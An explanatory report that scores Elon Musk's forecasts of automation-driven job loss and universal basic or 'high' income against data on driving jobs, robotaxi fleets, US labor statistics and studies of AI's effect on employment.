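# Elon Musk's forecasts of automation-driven job loss and universal basic income

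## What Musk has predicted since 2016

Elon Musk, who runs the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, has predicted since 2016 that self-driving vehicles will put drivers out of work, that AI and robots will then make the remaining jobs unnecessary, and that governments will have to replace the lost wages by paying everyone an income. He has a commercial interest in the first two steps because his companies sell or plan to sell self-driving cars, humanoid robots and AI. Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone “universal high income”* makes the same point about Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, which would earn him a great deal if it replaced human workers.

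### Basic income and high income

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment from the state to every person, whatever their work or wealth, and large enough for basic needs. Most existing benefits don't meet every part of this definition. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Fortune (2026) that unemployment insurance, for instance, goes only to people who have previously been employed. Most basic income trials are not universal either, since they usually pay people on low incomes. Finland's 2017 experiment was to cover 2,000 randomly selected welfare recipients.

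Supporters disagree about whether a UBI should replace other benefits. The Independent's *Elon Musk says people should receive a universal income* mentions a May 2016 British poll in which two thirds of the public backed a UBI, described by the pollsters as a substitute for other social security payments. The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), which promotes research and debate on the subject, recommends against including replacement in the definition. The choice substantially affects the policy's cost and who gains from it. Musk took no side in the remarks that follow.

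"Universal high income" is Musk's own term. He used it in November 2023 in a conversation with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister (Fortune, 2023), and has used it since for a future in which everyone has a high standard of living, not just a basic one. He has been less clear about how people would reach that standard. In one version, robots produce so much that goods become cheap enough for anyone to live well. In another, which he put forward in April 2026, the federal government sends out checks. Karl Widerquist, a philosopher who has written on UBI for decades, calls the idea "little more than a rebranding" of UBI in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*. That seems fair for the checks, which differ from a UBI only in their size, though Musk has given little detail about the scheme. It fits the first version less well, because a fall in prices is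 not a payment.

### The CNBC interview of November 2016

According to BIEN, Musk first spoke about universal basic income (UBI) on 4 November 2016, four days before the US presidential election, in a live telephone interview on the business channel CNBC. The interviewers were the CNBC anchor Carl Quintanilla and Ron Baron, one of Tesla's larger investors. Musk said only a few sentences about income in the half-hour interview. *Elon Musk holds forth on the election and more* (Boyle, 2016) lists solar roofs, Tesla's merger with the panel maker SolarCity, SpaceX's return to flight and the two presidential candidates among the other topics.

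Musk said there was "a pretty good chance" that automation would lead to a universal basic income "or something like that". He added, "I'm not sure what else one would do", as quoted in *Elon Musk Thinks Automation Will Lead to a Universal Basic Income* (David Z. Morris, 2016). BIEN's version of the quotation also includes "I think that is what would happen", which is firmer than the sentences before it.

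This forecast is very loose. A "pretty good chance" could mean 55 percent or 85 percent, "something like that" could include policies that fall short of a UBI, and Musk named no date, country or amount. He expected a UBI because he could not think of an alternative. Morris gives supporters' usual economic argument: as industries from transport to food production automate, demand for labor falls while machines keep producing a surplus, and unless someone redistributes that surplus, inequality grows until it threatens social and economic stability.

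Musk was fairly cheerful about what people would do with the time. He predicted that they would do "more complex things, more interesting things" and would certainly have more leisure. He worried instead about how people would fit into a world with advanced AI. Mott quotes him in *Elon Musk Says We Are Going to End Up Receiving Basic Income* as calling that perhaps the toughest battle he could think of.

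He also talked about trucks, and sounded much less like someone predicting mass unemployment. He said the truck driver's role would "sort of translate to 'fleet manager'", which he thought was a more interesting job than driving. Crosbie, in *Elon Musk Wants to Replace Truck Drivers With "Fleet Managers"*, notes that Musk gave little idea of what a fleet manager would do all day. If one manager looks after ten trucks, nine drivers still need other work. Within the same half hour, Musk had described automation both as a reason to pay everyone and as a way for a driver to get a better job.

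### Later remarks, 2017 to 2022

In February 2017, at a summit in Dubai where he also forecast how self-driving vehicles would affect drivers, Musk stressed that his predictions were "not things I wish will happen" but things he thought probable, as BIEN's *Elon Musk reaffirms UBI prediction at World Government Summit* records. That July he told the National Governors Association that "robots will be able to do everything better than us" and that transport workers would be the first to lose their jobs. *Elon Musk* (Clifford, 2017) reports that he called this the scariest problem he knew of and admitted he was not sure what to do about it, though he had offered a tentative answer eight months earlier.

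In 2018 Musk returned to the subject on Twitter (now X), writing that a universal income would become necessary over time "if AI takes over most human jobs" (McGlauflin and Abrams, 2023, *Elon Musk says AI will remove need for jobs*). Because the claim is conditional, even someone who thinks AI will never take most jobs could agree with it.

On 24 July 2020, as Congress debated a second round of pandemic relief, Musk wrote that another stimulus package was "not in the best interests of the people". Eckhouse (2020), in *Elon Musk opposes second stimulus package*, reported this alongside the $465 million government loan that Tesla took during the previous recession. Digital Trends' *Elon Musk advocates for universal basic income instead of second stimulus check* reported that he reaffirmed his support for UBI in the same thread. These posts gave an opinion about what the government should do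 during a pandemic, not a forecast of when machines will replace workers.

Musk gave his fullest reasoning in August 2021 at AI Day, a Tesla technology and recruiting event, where he announced the Tesla Bot, the humanoid robot later called Optimus. It was to stand about 5 feet 8 inches tall, weigh 125 pounds, carry 45 pounds, and use the same autonomous driving systems as Tesla's cars. *Elon Musk unveils Tesla robot, baffling analysts and thrilling the Internet* (Chris Morris, 2021) describes a machine meant for dangerous and repetitive work. Musk also wanted it to run errands, such as going to the store for groceries.

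He then turned to the whole economy, which he sees as labor at its foundation. Even capital equipment, he said in remarks that Inverse quoted, is "just distilled labor", meaning that people had to build the machines. So a robot that can do physical work ends the shortage of labor, and ends it permanently if robots can also build robots. Musk concluded from this that a UBI would be needed. He didn't explain, presumably because he found it obvious, that when labor is no longer scarce, employers have little reason to pay people for it, and those who live on wages need money from somewhere else.

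When Musk introduced the Tesla Bot in 2021, he said, "In the future, physical work will be a choice." He also said that a universal basic income would be necessary in the long term, but "not right now because this robot doesn't work", according to Hot Air's *Elon Musk introduces Tesla Bot* (2021). A year later, the robot still largely didn't work. At the next AI Day, in September 2022, Tesla showed a robot that could "raise the roof", a dance move, and not much more, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk shows off a robot that can ‘raise the roof.’* (2022). The newspaper added that Musk is notorious for missing deadlines, including those for full self-driving.

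### How the chain can break

By the summer of 2017 Musk had stated every part of the prediction: automation would replace drivers first, then all other workers, and a universal basic income (UBI) would follow. Each later step could fail even if the one before it came true, so a new robotaxi is not in itself evidence for a UBI.

Self-driving trucks will not replace drivers until companies buy them and regulators allow them on the road with empty cabs. Musk allowed for regulatory delay in 2016. He told CNBC that regulators would need "a few years" of data after trucks could drive themselves, and he put the requirement for consumer cars at six billion miles or more. By then, Tesla cars had driven at least 222 million miles with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, or under 4 percent of that figure. Those miles were driven with a person behind the wheel.

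If self-driving trucks put drivers out of work, the drivers may find other jobs, as most displaced workers eventually have in the past. Musk says that this time there will be no other jobs, because robots will be better at everything. But people could still have a comparative advantage in some tasks, which means they give up less of something else to do them. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because an hour spent typing is an hour not spent on surgery. People could likewise keep working alongside superior robots as long as the robots are scarce and have more valuable things to do. This argument fails if robots become so plentiful and cheap that nobody needs to ration them, which is what Musk expects, though even then customers may want a human nurse or priest. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how many robots there will be and how much an hour of their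 work will cost, and less about what they will be able to do.

Whether to adopt a UBI is a political decision. In 2016, the year of Musk's CNBC interview, Swiss voters rejected one by a wide margin. The British government also rejected the idea, and Damian Hinds, then the employment minister, argued that even a modest scheme would raise taxes and weaken the motivation to work. Mass unemployment would weaken the objection about motivation, since there is little point in protecting the motivation to do jobs that no longer exist. But it would not address the objection about taxes, and it would shrink the income taxes that now pay for much of what governments do. Governments also have other options, including longer unemployment insurance, public jobs, a shorter working week, or benefits for the poor alone. Marinescu makes a better case for a UBI than Musk does, arguing that nobody knows how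 many people AI will put out of work, or for how long, and that a payment to everyone does not depend on getting those numbers right.

Someone can consistently think each of the three steps likely and the whole chain unlikely. For illustration, if each step has an 80 percent chance, assuming that the one before it has happened, the chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. At 60 percent each, it is about 22 percent. A country might also adopt a UBI to simplify its welfare system, with every driver still at work, and that would not confirm a forecast of a UBI "due to automation".

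### What can be scored

A forecast can be scored only if it specifies what will happen, by when, and how to measure it. A hypothetical forecast that "by the end of 2035, fewer than 30 percent of Americans aged 16 and over will have a job" does all this, and anyone could check it against official statistics. Musk has rarely been that specific. "Physical work will be a choice," for example, provides none of these details in usable form. His Dubai forecast about drivers gave a time frame in years, so it can turn out wrong. The CNBC remark, the speech to the governors, the 2018 post and the AI Day comments gave no dates, so one can say only that they have not come true yet. One can still ask whether the world is moving in the direction they describe.

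Musk's July 2020 posts and his April 2026 call for federal checks are policy advice, which events cannot prove true or false as they can a forecast. News reports often confuse the two, and a headline that says Musk is "calling for" a basic income may be based on a remark in which he only said he expected one.

Whether a forecast about jobs is judged correct can depend on the measure used. The best-known measure is the unemployment rate, the share of the labor force that is out of work. The labor force includes only people who have a job or are looking for one, so the rate doesn't count anyone who has given up looking. The employment-population ratio is a simpler measure, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job.

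In a hypothetical town with 1,000 people of that age, 600 have jobs and 25 are looking for work. The labor force is 625, the unemployment rate is 4 percent and the employment-population ratio is 60 percent. Machines then take over 100 of the jobs.

| | With jobs | Looking | Labor force | Unemployment rate | Employment-population ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 600 | 25 | 625 | 4.0% | 60% |
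| All 100 look for work | 500 | 125 | 625 | 20.0% | 50% |
| All 100 have given up | 500 | 25 | 525 | 4.8% | 50% |

At first the unemployment rate jumps to 20 percent. Then the 100 decide there is no work for them and stop looking, and economists call them discouraged workers. The rate falls back to 4.8 percent, close to where it started, although a sixth of the town's jobs are gone and none has come back. The employment-population ratio stays at 50 percent throughout. But that ratio also falls when people retire or stay in school longer, so it can decline in an aging country even without automation.

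The difference between being unemployed and not working matters more than usual for Musk's prediction. If work became optional and everyone had a comfortable income, hardly anyone would look for a job, so the unemployment rate could be close to zero even if almost nobody worked.

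## The 2017 forecast that self-driving vehicles would put drivers out of work

At the World Government Summit in Dubai on 13 February 2017, Mohammad Al Gergawi, a United Arab Emirates cabinet minister, interviewed Musk on stage and asked what was coming next in technology. Musk answered that self-driving cars would have the nearest impact. He called them "a great convenience" but said that driving "might be the single largest employer of people", and that someone would have to work out new roles for those people. Smart Cities World Forums' *Tesla launches in UAE as CEO predicts future of mass autonomy* (2017) also reports his guess that almost all new cars would be "capable of full autonomy in about ten years", or around February 2027.

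His second date was 2037. He said the disruption would take about 20 years, which was a short time to have "something like 12-15 percent of the workforce be unemployed", as Newsweek quotes him. He kept to that date in a July appearance covered by Clifford, predicting that there would be no steering wheel in 20 years. In Dubai, he went on from the loss of driving and other jobs to the need for a basic income and the question of how people without work would find meaning. BIEN (2017) prints the passage in full.

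Musk's forecast was cautious compared with that of Travis Kalanick, then the head of Uber. Kalanick told the same summit that self-driving cars could eliminate traffic jams in as few as five years, according to a press release from the World Government Summit (2017).

### How many people drive for a living

Reports differ on whose workforce Musk meant. *Humans must merge with machines or become irrelevant in AI age*, a CNBC article (Kharpal, 2017), paraphrases him as saying 12 to 15 percent of the "global workforce", and WorkingNation, a site about jobs and training, paraphrases him in almost the same words. Newsweek and Electrek's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk says ‘almost all new cars will be self-driving’* quote the sentence directly, without "global". The summit's press release has only "12%-15% job loss". CNBC therefore probably added "global", which was reasonable, since Musk was addressing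 officials from 139 countries and had just been talking about how many cars there are in the world.

The word "unemployed" is also a problem, because a displaced driver may find another job. Musk had just talked about finding these people new roles, so he is unlikely to have expected all of them to stay out of work permanently. The more charitable reading is that 12 to 15 percent was his estimate of how many people would be displaced.

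Even on that reading, the number is too high for the United States. The Commerce Department's *The Employment Impact of Autonomous Vehicles*, published the same year, reports that 15.5 million US workers were in occupations that self-driving vehicles might affect in 2015. Supply Chain Dive puts this at 11.3 percent of US jobs, close enough to Musk's range to suggest that he had a similar count in mind.

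But driving is not the main job of most of those people. Motor vehicle operators, whose main task is to move people or goods, numbered 3.8 million. The economists classed the other 11.7 million as "other on-the-job drivers", such as construction workers, repairers, home care aides and police officers, who drive to the place where their main work starts. A plumber with a self-driving van, for example, would still have to do the repairs, but could prepare invoices on the way. The economists thought that this larger group might well gain from self-driving vehicles, through higher productivity and better working conditions. They were less hopeful about the motor vehicle operators, who were older, less educated and worse paid than the typical worker.

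The study's 15.5 million workers are 11.3 percent of its total, so the total is about 137 million, of whom 2.8 percent are motor vehicle operators. The low end of Musk's range, 12 percent, would be 16.5 million people. Even if all 15.5 million lost their jobs, including every trucker, bus driver, cabbie, plumber and home care aide in the country, the number would be about a million below Musk's low end.

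The total of 137 million workers is close to the number of Americans on payrolls at the time, which suggests that the study left out most self-employed drivers, including those on Uber and Lyft. Another million drivers would raise drivers' share of the total only from 2.8 to about 3.5 percent.

Musk's figure is harder to rule out if it refers to the whole world. The global labor force was roughly 3.4 billion people in 2017, so 12 to 15 percent of it is between 400 and 510 million. Musk put the number of cars in the world at 2 billion. His figure would therefore require one paid driver for every four or five cars, which is hard to believe because most cars are family cars. Many people in poorer countries drive rickshaws and motorcycle taxis, which he did not count, but there would have to be hundreds of millions of these drivers to make up the difference.

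### The fleet-turnover argument

Musk based his 20-year estimate on fleet turnover, the time new vehicles need to replace all those on the road. He said there are about 2 billion cars and factories can build about 100 million a year, so replacing them all would take 20 years. He sensibly concluded that the moment when self-driving cars appear "will not be the point when we see a massive impact on people". Electrek quotes this conclusion, but most of the coverage left it out. In the same conversation he called the change "very quick", so he evidently considered two decades quick.

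The division assumes that every new car is self-driving from the first day, but Musk expected carmakers to need about ten years to get there. Combining his two dates gives a slower transition, assuming the self-driving share of new cars rises evenly from zero in 2017 to 100 percent in 2027 and stays there, the total number of cars remains at 2 billion, and owners scrap the oldest cars first.

| Year | Self-driving share of new cars | Self-driving share of all cars |
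|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0% | 0% |
| 2022 | 50% | 6% |
| 2027 | 100% | 25% |
| 2032 | 100% | 50% |
| 2037 | 100% | 75% |
| 2047 | 100% | 100% |

From 2017 to 2027, factories build a billion cars. On average half of them are self-driving, which makes 500 million, or a quarter of the world's cars. Over the next ten years they build another billion, all self-driving, and the cars scrapped all date from before 2017. That brings the number of self-driving cars to 1.5 billion, or 75 percent. On Musk's numbers, a quarter of the world's cars would still need a human driver in 2037. If the ten-year rise in self-driving production started in 2027 instead, 25 percent of cars would be self-driving in 2037.

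None of this translates directly into job losses, because most of these cars have no paid driver. In a hypothetical city with 100,000 cars, including 500 taxis, replacing every taxi with a robotaxi would put all the taxi drivers out of work but make only 0.5 percent of the city's cars self-driving. If 50,000 commuters switched to self-driving cars instead, the share would be 50 percent, but the taxi drivers might lose little work.

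Commercial vehicles also turn over faster than private cars. On a Tesla earnings call in January 2025, transcribed by Fortune (2025), Musk said a private car is used for about 10 of the 168 hours in a week. Taxis and trucks work far longer hours and wear out sooner. Their owners also have a stronger reason to replace them early. The median heavy-truck driver in the US trucking industry earned $60,320 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Truck Transportation*. A company that can save that much every year, before benefits, and can run the truck while a human would be asleep won't wait 20 years for its old truck to wear out. So the timeline in the fleet-turnover argument could easily be too slow for drivers, even though it is too fast for cars.

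### Driving jobs since 2017

Almost ten years after the speech, American truckers show no sign of displacement. Federal employment projections, which include the self-employed, put the number of heavy-truck drivers at about 1.9 million in 2016 and 2,235,100 in 2024, a rise of more than a sixth. They project another 4 percent growth by 2034, to about 2.3 million. Unlike the growth up to 2024, which has already happened, the 2034 figure is weak evidence, because official projections mostly extend existing trends and would probably miss a sudden change in technology.

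More recent data cover the trucking industry, which employed 1,471,300 people in October 2026, about 5,000 more than in July, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' preliminary count. That total includes mechanics, loaders and supervisors but excludes the many truckers who work directly for retailers, builders and manufacturers. Only about 900,000 of the industry's workers in 2025 were heavy-truck drivers.

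Pay has also held up, with average hourly earnings in the industry at $33.66 in September 2026, slightly above June's $33.43. The prices that trucking companies receive rose by about 10 percent between July and October. Fuel or demand may explain the increase, but a large supply of cheap driverless freight would have pushed prices down.

If these numbers do fall, automation won't necessarily be the cause, because trucking employment also follows the amount of freight. In 2023 the industry's output fell by 4.4 percent and its labor input by 4.1 percent, and labor input fell another 3 percent in 2024. Driverless trucks carried practically no freight in those years, so they don't explain the decline.

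Taxi and ride-hail drivers are much harder to track. Most ride-hail drivers are self-employed, so payroll surveys miss them. When passengers switch to robotaxis, these drivers aren't fired but wait longer between fares, earn less per hour, and perhaps go home early or give up the work after a few months. Their earnings would fall well before any count of jobs did, and they would count as employed for as long as they kept driving.

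### Robotaxis on the road in late 2026

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, counted 15 US metropolitan areas where they were carrying passengers. Most were in a few of those areas: a Bloomberg breakdown from September lists more than 1,200 in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, and about 50 each in Orlando and Houston (reproduced in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

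Tesla's robotaxi service started later and is smaller. Musk's predicted dates for its cars have been too early. In Dubai he still expected a Tesla to be able to drive itself under most conditions by the end of 2017. In January 2025 he promised unsupervised driving in Austin by that June. Tesla did open its robotaxi service there in June, but with an employee in each car to monitor it, and didn't offer the public rides without one until January 2026. Musk had also planned for 500 cars by the end of 2025. 刘 (2026) reported in *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后*, for China's National Business Daily, that about 20 were running unsupervised in June 2026, all in Austin.

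The fleet then grew sharply, passing 1,300 by 2 December, according to a crowd-sourced count in Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. It includes the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla's mileage is harder to interpret. The company reported 380,000 unsupervised miles in July, according to Compton (2026) in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, and 10 million "autonomous" miles in December. Kothari points out that Tesla did not make clear whether the larger figure includes miles with a human monitor. This distinction is the one that matters for jobs, because Tesla still pays wages when an employee rides in the robotaxi.

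Together the two companies have about 5,300 vehicles. A robotaxi that never stopped could do the work of about four people on 40-hour weeks, so the whole fleet could replace at most about 22,000 full-time drivers, or 0.6 percent of the 3.8 million motor vehicle operators in the Commerce Department study. The true number must be well below that, because the cars have to charge and Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

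Hubbard's ride figures allow a better estimate for that state. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. If a human driver manages 20 rides in a shift and works five days a week, those rides would take about 3,600 full-time drivers. Some passengers would otherwise have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home, so drivers have lost work equal to fewer than 3,600 full-time jobs. Drivers in San Francisco, which has the largest fleet, could still notice the loss.

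Robotaxis also create some work. Stumpf (2026) notes in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that Waymo needs remote operators as well as vehicles. 刘 quotes the finance chief of the Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai, who lists ground crews, maintenance and remote staff among the costs that outsiders overlook. These jobs are the closest so far to the "fleet managers" Musk mentioned in his 2016 interview.

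### What the two dates require

The ten-year forecast comes due in February 2027 and will miss by a very wide margin. If "almost all" means 90 percent, factories would have to build 90 million fully self-driving cars a year. Waymo's ambitious plan to grow from 4,000 vehicles to 20,000 by the end of 2027 would add about 14,000 a year, or one in every 7,000 new cars.

Musk's forecast can't be rescued by counting every Tesla built since late 2016 as "capable" of full autonomy and lacking only the software, which is the best defence of it. Tesla built fewer than 2 million cars in 2025, under 2 percent of the 100 million that Musk gave for the whole industry. The defence is also generous. Musk said in Dubai that Teslas already had the sensors for full autonomy and probably enough computing power, but he hinted in the same talk that the computer might need an upgrade, and the system Tesla sells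 to private buyers is still called Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

Musk's forecast could still come true by 2037, and the pace of deployment is an argument in its favor. Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles and about one more year to drive the next 10 million. By August 2026 it had passed 200 million. Stumpf reports that it was also aiming for 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling its fleet in little more than two months.

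Growth like that makes today's small totals a bad guide to the next decade. If the number of robotaxis reached 20,000 at the end of 2027 and then doubled every year, there would be about 20 million by the end of 2037. If it doubled every 15 months, there would be about 5 million, which is more than the number of motor vehicle operators in the United States in 2015. Few products grow that fast for ten years, and robotaxis could run out of willing cities or paying passengers first. Most of Tesla's are in Texas and Florida, where the rules are looser than in other states. But a total close to either of these would seriously threaten drivers' jobs by Musk's deadline, although the United States would still fall short of his 12 to 15 percent.

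Robotaxis alone would not make Musk's forecast come true, because more Americans drive heavy trucks for a living than taxis, and a Cybercab cannot replace a truck. Driverless trucking is at an earlier stage than robotaxis. Aurora, one of the leading US developers, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with no one in the driver's seat in the spring of 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the seat at the truck manufacturer's request.

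## The 2023 forecast that no job will be needed

On 2 November 2023, hours after the British government's AI Safety Summit ended at Bletchley Park, Rishi Sunak interviewed Musk on stage in London. Sunak, whose party was pressing him to get more Britons back into work, asked about the labor market and said the idea of AI taking jobs was "still a concern" (Forrest, 2023, *Sunak clashes with Elon Musk*). Musk said, "There will come a point where no job is needed." *Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs* (Henshall, 2023) quotes him as saying that people could keep a job for personal satisfaction, but AI would "be able to do everything".

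In Dubai six years earlier, Musk had talked about 12 to 15 percent of the workforce losing their jobs over 20 years. In London he extended the forecast to every job and gave no date. Fortune quotes him as saying, "It's hard to say exactly what that moment is". *Elon Musk says AI will create a future* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he thought the technology was growing in capability "by perhaps five or tenfold per year". That rate doesn't help to date the end of work, because a system that scores ten times higher on some scale might do ten times as many of a lawyer's tasks, or only a few more.

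"Needed" is also ambiguous. A job can be needed because only a person can do the work or because the worker depends on the income, and capable machines remove only the first need.

### Work and meaning

Sunak objected on other grounds. "I'm someone who believes work gives you meaning," he told Musk, and he asked where people would find drive and purpose without it. He accepted that AI was causing anxiety about jobs, but said Britons should think of it as a "co-pilot" and that good education was the best way to help them adapt. That is sensible advice if jobs change, but it doesn't help much if Musk is right that no job will be needed.

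Musk partly shared the worry. In Dubai in 2017 he had called meaning a harder problem than income, since many people feel useful because of their jobs. He raised the problem again in London but concluded that AI filling most jobs was "probably a good thing", because so many of them are "uncomfortable or dangerous or tedious". In May 2024, at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, he asked whether a person's life has meaning if computers and robots can do everything better.

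Evidence about people without jobs gives Sunak only limited support. Unemployed people tend to be much less satisfied with their lives than the loss of income alone would explain, but retired people mostly don't show the same drop. Part of the harm therefore seems to come from being out of work when others expect you to have a job, and that part might fade if nobody was expected to have one. However, most retirees can look back on decades of work, and a generation that never worked could feel differently.

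### Ten to twenty years

At VivaTech, Musk said that if AI turned out well, probably none of us would have a job. In November 2025 he predicted that work would be optional in 10 to 20 years, and he kept to that range in January 2026. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Says Jobs May Become Optional and Money May Lose Relevance* reports that he compared working to growing vegetables in the backyard, which some people do because they enjoy it, though anyone can buy vegetables in a store. He expected millions of robots to make work optional, including Tesla's Optimus, which was still behind schedule.

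Ioana Marinescu, an economist who favors a basic income, agrees that work is heading toward full automation but doubts the timing. She told Fortune (2025) that AI is improving fast and that language models can be used in many white-collar careers. But she argued that physical work is harder to automate because the machines are expensive and highly specialized, and engineers have been improving them since the industrial revolution, so each further gain tends to be harder to get.

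The argument about cost is stronger than the one about diminishing returns. Motors and gears are old technology, but robots have also lacked software that could handle an unfamiliar kitchen or building site, and serious progress on that software began only a few years ago. A humanoid robot is also meant to avoid specialization, since one machine could do many jobs, but it would still have to be cheap and reliable enough to compete with a person.

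Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, rejected the forecast. "I think there's always going to be work," he said when the Fox News host Laura Ingraham asked him about it, and added that more jobs had always followed increases in productivity. The Irish Times (2025) described him as floundering. His historical point is broadly right, but Musk expects AI and robots to break that pattern.

### The White House remarks of September 2026

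On 29 September 2026, Musk sounded much more like Bessent. After a lunch for technology executives, he stood next to President Trump outside the West Wing and told reporters that an "age of abundance" with a universal high income was by far the most likely outcome. He said everyone in the world could have better medical care than he himself has now. When a reporter called back, "Not if they haven't got a job," Musk answered that jobs "have always changed" (Stanciuc, 2026, *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare*).

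He gave the example of the human computers who once filled whole buildings, calculating bank interest by hand. He said nobody wants that work back. He also repeated Trump's point that unemployment had not increased and said that demand for workers was strong. Kanchwala (2026), in *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*, interpreted this as a prediction that roles would evolve without mass job loss.

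Musk may have changed his mind, or he may have been describing the next few years while still expecting work to become unnecessary later. Jay Hilotin of Gulf News (2026) preferred the second reading and wrote that demand for labor could remain strong "during the transition". Musk himself talked about current demand and didn't say how long it would last.

Musk's remarks in 2025 support Hilotin. That autumn he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that there would be "a high demand for jobs, but not necessarily the same jobs" (quoted in Alleyne, 2025, *Elon Musk Predicts AI 'Tsunami' Will Purge Desk Jobs*). Less than a month later he predicted that work would become optional. He evidently held both views at once, and they are compatible because someone can expect plenty of jobs in 2027 and no need for any in 2045. At the White House, with the president beside him, he gave only the reassuring view, which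 suited the president.

The human computers are still a poor guide to the later period. They could move to other work because the machines that replaced them could only calculate. If AI can do everything, as Musk said in London, it can also do any job that displaced workers might move to.

### The labor market since November 2023

The US labor market weakened between November 2023, when Musk spoke to Sunak, and November 2026. The figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the payroll changes are its first estimates. The participation rate is the share of people aged 16 and over who are in the labor force.

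| | November 2023 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Employment-population ratio | 60.5% | 59.3% |
| Participation rate | 62.8% | 61.8% |
| Change in payrolls that month | +199,000 | −6,000 |

The employment-population ratio fell by 1.2 percentage points. With about 275 million Americans aged 16 and over, that means 3.3 million fewer people are working than would be at the 2023 ratio. If labor force participation had stayed at 62.8 percent, an unemployment rate of 4.0 percent would have left the employment-population ratio at 60.3 percent. Higher unemployment therefore explains about 0.2 points of the fall, and lower participation explains the other 1.0.

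Either discouraged workers or an aging population would produce this pattern. Roughly 84 percent of Americans aged 25 to 54 are in the labor force, compared with about 19 percent of those aged 65 and over. If one percent of the adult population shifted from the younger group to the older, the overall participation rate would fall by about 0.65 percentage points, even if the rate within each group stayed the same.

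Aging is commonly estimated to lower the participation rate by around 0.2 percentage points a year, or 0.6 over three years. The remaining 0.4 points amount to 1.1 million people, but illness, longer study and survey errors would account for some of that. If aging lowers the rate by 0.3 points a year instead, only 0.1 points remain. The fall in participation could therefore include some displacement by AI, but not much.

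Lower immigration greatly reduces the number of workers but barely changes these percentages. About 66.5 percent of foreign-born adults were in the labor force in 2024, a somewhat higher share than among other adults. Removing a million of them from the population would shrink the labor force by 665,000 people but lower the participation rate by only about 0.02 percentage points.

When the labor force is barely growing, employers don't have to add many jobs to keep the unemployment rate steady, which helps to explain how payrolls could fall while unemployment stayed low. In September employers added 29,000 jobs and the rate was 4.2 percent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026). In November payrolls fell by 6,000, but the rate was lower than in September. That fall is far too small to distinguish from zero, since the survey's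 margin of error is more than 100,000.

In Britain, unemployment rose further, from about 4 percent in late 2023 to 5.1 percent in the three months to October 2025. AI is not the only possible cause there either, because the government raised payroll taxes on employers in April 2025.

### Studies of AI's effect on employment

National totals can hide heavy losses in a small group. Economists therefore compare occupations by their AI exposure, a measure of how many of their tasks AI could do or is used for. If AI is destroying jobs, employment should fall fastest in the most exposed occupations.

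The Budget Lab, a policy research center at Yale University, found no clear link between AI use and employment in an analysis dated 14 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). When the lab first examined the question in 2025, it measured how quickly the mix of occupations was changing. If an economy goes from 50 clerks and 50 nurses to 40 clerks and 60 nurses, for example, 10 percent of its workers would have to switch occupation to restore the old mix. The lab found that the US mix had changed only slightly faster since the release of ChatGPT than it did when the internet arrived. A measure this broad would detect a large shift across the economy but could easily miss a decline in employment among junior programmers.

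In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) studied recent graduates, the group that many people expected AI to hurt first. They used individual records for June, July and August 2026 from the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official unemployment rate. Graduates' unemployment is especially high in summer, so they compared those months with earlier summers. They also compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young workers without degrees, a method called difference-in-differences. If unemployment rose by one percentage point among both recent and older graduates, for example, a weak economy would be a better explanation than something that affects only newcomers.

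Fairlie and Wu found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 and no significant rise relative to either comparison group. They then counted people who say they want a job but aren't looking for one. This added nearly two points to recent graduates' unemployment rate, but the wider measure hadn't risen significantly either. That makes it less likely that the standard rate is missing a rise in joblessness because discouraged graduates have stopped looking for work. Fairlie and Wu did find some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was related to how easily an occupation can be done remotely, which could reflect AI or employers' attitudes to remote work.

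The best-known evidence for job loss from AI is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, published in August 2025 and revised in August 2026. They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many US employers. In the 2025 version, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones since late 2022, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The comparison controlled for company-wide shocks, so a bad year at one employer doesn't explain the gap. Anthropic, which sells AI models, has also reported tentative evidence of slower hiring at ages 22 to 25 in exposed occupations.

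These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Fairlie and Wu measured whether young graduates were unemployed, while the Stanford economists measured how many young people worked in particular occupations. If a graduate can't find a programming job and takes one in a hotel, employment in programming is lower but unemployment is no higher. The graduate has still lost something, probably including pay, but does have a job.

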